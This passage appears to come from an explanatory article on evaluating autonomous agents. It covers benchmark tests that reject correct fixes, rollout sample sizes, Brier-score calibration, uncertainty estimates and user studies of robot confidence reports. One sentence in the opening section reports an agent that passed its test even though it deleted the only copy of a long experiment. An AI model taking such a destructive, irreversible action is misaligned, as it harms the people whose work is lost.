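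### When the test itself is wrong

An outcome test can fail an agent that completed its task. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of real software bugs that uses automated tests to check whether an agent's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training.

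If the tests reject one correct solution in five, even a perfect agent scores 80%, and a user who demands 85% will reject every honest agent. Users of Frozen Lake had a similar problem because its official threshold was higher than any agent could reach.

Combined with the other fault, this one may change the ranking of agents, because it can affect some more than others. Suppose one agent fixes 70% of the bugs correctly. The tests reject a fifth of its correct fixes because they require an arbitrary detail, such as a particular error message, so it scores 56%. Another agent fixes only 60%, but it saw the official solutions in training and reproduces the required details every time. It scores 60% and looks like the better programmer.

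Tests can also pass work they should fail. In one case, an agent passed because it solved its task, even though it had deleted the only copy of a long experiment. Such errors may still be common when the threshold is set on an outcome, but they are easier to find than errors in a reward function, because anyone who understands the task can compare the result with the verdict.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards of success that no algorithm can score. Somebody has to read the results of such work, as the evaluators at Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index do. This is slow, but a person who reads a rejected solution can notice that it was correct. Lowering the pass mark from all of the tests to nine in ten is no substitute, because it would accept wrong repairs that fail one good test along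 with correct repairs that fail one faulty test.

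## How accurate are these forecasts, and do they help people decide?

A confidence score computed before a run can be wrong because the computer simulated too few runs, because its world model is inaccurate, or because conditions changed after the forecast. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. For example, simulating a million deliveries would make the score very precise, but the score still wouldn't account for a road that closed after the forecast.

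### Too few simulated runs

In calm air, all 25 simulated flights of the surveillance drone visited three targets, so the score for "three or more" was 1. If the drone's true failure rate were $f$, the chance of 25 successes in a row would be $(1-f)^{25}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.11$$

At the usual 95% level, then, 25 perfect flights can't rule out a drone that fails one mission in nine. The same calculation for other numbers of rollouts gives:

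| Rollouts, all successful | Highest failure rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Estimates are even less certain when results are mixed. In the made-up set of windy flights, 14 of 25 (56%) visited at least three targets. With the standard margin of error, the true rate could be roughly 36% to 75%. That range corresponds to pass-or-fail scores from −0.28 to 0.5, or from "bad" to "good" on the drone's scale. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many flights.

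Small samples badly distort outcome assessment (OA) when failures are rare and severe. The fast doughnut truck loses its load to the gang in one rollout in ten and has a true OA of about 0.71. In a set of 10 rollouts, the gang has a 35% chance of never catching the truck, which gives an OA of 1, and a 19% chance of catching it exactly twice, which gives 0.45.

More rollouts solve this problem if there is time to run them. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), a ground robot has 60 seconds of driving time to cross a small area. Each of its scores comes from 10 rollouts, which take about 46 seconds in total in a realistic simulator. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 rollouts without a failure, or about 23 minutes. Reporting the count along with the score, however, takes no extra simulation time.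 If the label "very good" came with "10 out of 10 simulated runs", a supervisor could see how little evidence supports it.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

Rollouts only show what happens in the agent's world model. The agent computes its confidence largely from that model, so a fault in the model may not show up in the confidence estimate. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate themselves. Checking the accuracy of the forecasts requires running the agent and comparing the forecasts with the results.

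For this comparison they suggest the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n - o_n)^2$$

Here $f_n$ is the forecast probability of success on run $n$, and $o_n$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts are, regardless of how well the agent performs. A truck that gets caught on every run, and forecasts this every time, has a perfect score of 0.

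The calculation also needs a probability rather than an OA. The coin-toss agent that returns −5 or 25 has an OA of 2/3 at a threshold of 0, or 0.83 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reading that as an 83% chance of success would give an average Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the correct forecast of 50%. This mistake is easy to make because *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports its outcome scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

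### A world model with memory and randomness

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, built a learned world model and tested its forecasts in this way. They trained it on recorded episodes of random actions, so that it wouldn't depend on any one task or policy. A forecast starts from a single real observation and then repeats three steps until the episode ends:

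1. A planner chooses an action for the current state.
2. The model combines the state and action with a memory of the episode so far, and draws some random numbers.
3. From all of these, it computes the next state.

The random numbers differ from run to run, so the trajectories do too. The share of trajectories that succeed is the forecast probability of success.

The random numbers represent whatever the states and actions don't explain, such as noise or a hidden fault. During training, a second network called the encoder uses the recorded data to infer which numbers would help reproduce the next state. A penalty keeps the encoder's output close to a standard distribution, so after training, numbers drawn at random from that distribution can replace the encoder's. This design is called a variational autoencoder.

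Acharya and colleagues compared it with two simpler models. One had a memory but no randomness, so it predicted a single trajectory and could only forecast 0% or 100%. The other included randomness by predicting a bell curve for each next state, but it had no memory.

In the Cart Pole test, success meant keeping the pole upright for the whole episode. In the other test, Pusher, a two-jointed arm had to push a ball to a target without leaving it moving fast. Some versions of the tasks added noise to the actions. One version of Pusher varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% without including this in the data the models received. These are the Brier scores:

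| Task | Memory and randomness | Randomness only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Cart Pole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The full model did best in every row. On the noisy Cart Pole, both simpler models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Since the memory-only model can only output yes or no, its score of 0.485 means it was wrong on almost half the runs.

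Comparisons down a column are less meaningful, because the Brier score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a forecaster who says 95% before every run scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the particular run.

Most of the 0.118 in the first row probably reflects errors in the model, which a better model could reduce. Even a perfect model can't score 0 when noise decides the outcome, but the first row has no noise, so a perfect model should come close.

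Acharya and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts were calibrated. For example, about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success should succeed. On Pusher, the full model was the best calibrated, though not perfectly. The model without memory gave too many forecasts near 0% or 100%.

Because the model predicts whole trajectories, it can also estimate the chances of other outcomes. For one starting position, it predicted an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that the ball's speed would exceed 0.8 metres per second.

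### Forecasts in unfamiliar conditions

These tests provide little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are in conditions unlike the training data. A network will still produce a forecast in such conditions, but the percentage doesn't show that the situation is new. To detect such cases, *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) trains several copies of the model and measures how much their predictions disagree.

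Suppose every copy gives the ball a 50% chance of rolling left and a 50% chance of rolling right. The copies all predict a random result, and more training data wouldn't help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose half the copies give a 100% chance of left and the other half give a 100% chance of right. The average forecast is still 50%, but the copies haven't learned which way the ball rolls, and more data could settle it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

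Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If $p_i$ is the prediction of copy $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, then

$$\text{epistemic} = H(\bar{p}) - \text{average of } H(p_i)$$

The total uncertainty is $H(\bar{p})$, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate copies. In the rolling-ball example, the total is 1 bit in both cases. When every copy predicts 50%, the average entropy is also 1 bit, which leaves an epistemic part of 0. When each copy predicts either 0% or 100%, the average entropy is 0 and the epistemic part is 1 bit.

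Acharya and colleagues applied this to the Pusher arm, with 30 seconds to get the ball to its target:

| Conditions | Forecast chance of success | Total uncertainty (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.6% | 0.505 | 0.129 | 0.376 |
| Noise | 75.2% | 0.794 | 0.286 | 0.508 |
| Unfamiliar states | 84.3% | 0.843 | 0.153 | 0.690 |

Someone who looked only at the forecasts would choose to send the arm into unfamiliar conditions over noisy ones, even though total uncertainty is highest in the unfamiliar conditions. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between the copies' predictions. The bits measure uncertainty about the positions and speeds of the arm and ball, so the copies can predict very different paths for the ball and still mostly predict that it will arrive.

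The table doesn't show whether the forecasts came true. The arm might succeed 84% of the time in the unfamiliar conditions, or 40%. The extra column is still worth showing to a supervisor as a reason to test before relying on the forecast, but it doesn't show whether to lower the 84% or by how much.

Other researchers use past errors to correct forecasts. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to judge whether a robot's forecast of its own success is correct. On a simulated navigation task and with a real robot arm, the second model calibrated the forecasts as well as standard methods did. It was also very good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, even when the original forecasts were much worse at telling successes from failures.

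Israelsen and colleagues also point to conformal prediction, which Guyer and Dietterich have used to give a calibrated probability that an agent's return will fall within a range chosen by the user. Conformal prediction sets its margins from the errors on earlier runs. Its usual guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, an assumption that is weakest in unfamiliar conditions. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues wrote in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially for complex systems in novel situations.

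### When conditions change after the forecast

Even an accurate forecast goes out of date if, for example, somebody blocks the agent's route. The agent could recompute its confidence at every step, but that takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* proposes recomputing only when the agent observes something that its model gave a very low probability.

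The rule uses the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all the events less likely than the one observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e'\,:\,p(e') < p(e)} p(e')$$

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters that a delivery robot will have in view at a certain moment:

| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
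| Surprise index | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

Lower values mean more surprise. The agent recomputes its confidence when the index falls below 0.05, which here happens when it sees two or three craters. Even with an accurate model, 8% of these checks would trigger a false alarm, because two or three craters turn up that often.

The study tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to any of three goals. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust zones disturbed its steering. The robot picked its goal at random, by the highest confidence score at the start, or by the highest score with reassessment after surprises. It made 100 attempts with each method.

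When the obstacles stayed where the robot expected them, it delivered significantly more often with either method that used confidence scores than with random choice, and there was no difference between those two methods. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, it delivered significantly more often with reassessment than with either of the other methods. The robot's world model was a copy of the simulation except for the obstacles the robot hadn't seen yet, so this experiment isolates the effect of outdated information and doesn't show how well reassessment works when the model is wrong in other ways.

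In another test, obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30, or the reverse. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. The rise also matters, because a supervisor who took over from a struggling robot needs to know when to hand control back.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports that a surprise check takes about 0.003 seconds, while a new set of rollouts takes 46 seconds. Across seven trigger levels from 0 to 1, higher levels set off more reassessments, which took more computing time but kept the score closer to one recomputed at every step.

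The reference score came from the same world model with the same 10 rollouts, so the comparison shows only whether the robot's score was up to date, not whether it was correct. The robot must also recognize what has changed. In the live tests, its camera could read printed tags on the obstacles. A robot that detected only its own lack of progress could tell that something unexpected had happened, but its new rollouts would still lack the obstacle.

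### Do confidence reports improve decisions?

The largest experiment is Israelsen's from 2019, with 255 people recruited online. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, each participant saw 40 delivery problems and decided only whether to send the truck. One group saw the OA, another saw a score for the quality of the truck's planner, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

The planner score compares the truck's planning method with a slower, trusted one, and a value of 1 means that they do equally well. In one test by Israelsen and colleagues, a planner that looked 10 steps ahead scored 1.01 on a map with 13 junctions but only 0.43 on one with 45. The planner score helps to explain a poor OA. On the easiest of their three road maps, the truck had an OA of −1 when its planner hadn't finished its calculations, but a positive OA when it had. A supervisor who saw only the −1 might blame the roads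 and cancel the delivery, when the planner just needed more time.

Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for captures and a little for cancelling. Israelsen and Ahmed report that seeing either score, or both, strongly improved participants' results, had a weaker positive effect on their trust in the truck and barely affected how long they took to decide. Those who saw both scores did significantly better than the other groups.

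This payment scheme suggests that a probability of success might be even more useful. If a delivery earns $G$, a capture costs $L$ and cancelling costs $c$, sending the truck is the better choice when its probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{L - c}{G + L}$$

With invented values of 10, 40 and 5, the truck should go if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The truck that delivers on 75% of its runs should therefore go, but its OA at a threshold of 0 is −0.04, so someone who saw only that score could easily cancel the run.

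In a later online experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could abandon the task or let the robot drive itself, and they could also steer it themselves, switching between the two driving modes at any time. For some tasks, the robot first displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", while for others it displayed nothing.

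Each participant had a robot that either computed its reports from 100 simulated runs or picked them at random. The robots also differed in skill, with some following the best policy and others making half their moves at random. Nobody told the participants which kind they had.

Teams failed significantly less often with computed reports than without any. The effect was moderate, and participants also abandoned more tasks, so fewer failures didn't always mean more arrivals. Abandoning a task could be sensible because each one started with 5 bonus points, and participants lost all 5 if the robot failed but only 3 if they gave up. If the robot was more than 60% likely to fail, giving up at the start was better than letting it drive.

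People steered the robot more when it reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence. They tended to do this even when the reports were random, so a bad forecast can lead people to take over from a capable robot or rely on an incapable one.

Computed reports raised trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Better driving raised trust by about one standard deviation. This seems desirable, since a report about a poor driver should lower trust. In a related study, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found that reports improved performance, led to better choices between manual and automatic control, and increased trust. Israelsen and colleagues mention similar findings with a physical robot, whose successes and failures people could see.

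The clearest evidence that better forecasts help comes from image classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents. Warmsley and colleagues had 16 engineers and scientists work with two classifiers, each right about 80% of the time. One based its confidence on the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to accuracy. The other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Both issued a request for help when their confidence was low.

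In the first round, with eight participants, the results for 50 images were:

| | Ordinary confidence | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Needless corrections by people | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants also reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with learned confidence, and a second round with eight more people had similar results. The sample is small, all the participants had experience with AI, and labelling images is much simpler than supervising a robot. But the two classifiers were equally accurate, so the benefit must have come from people knowing better when to step in.

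None of this shows whether people can choose a sensible success threshold. Israelsen's participants decided only whether to send the truck. In the grid experiment, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed fixed the threshold at a return of 0, although they note that in real use the operator would choose it. With their rewards of −1 per move, +100 for the goal and −100 for a crater, a return of 0 means reaching the goal in about 100 moves. A participant could follow the advice without knowing the threshold or the rewards.

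The screen in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* lets a supervisor set the threshold. In 10 demonstrations with a real robot, a cardboard box blocked the way, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it around the box. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. Every run used a threshold of 100 seconds total time, and the supervisor was the study's first author.
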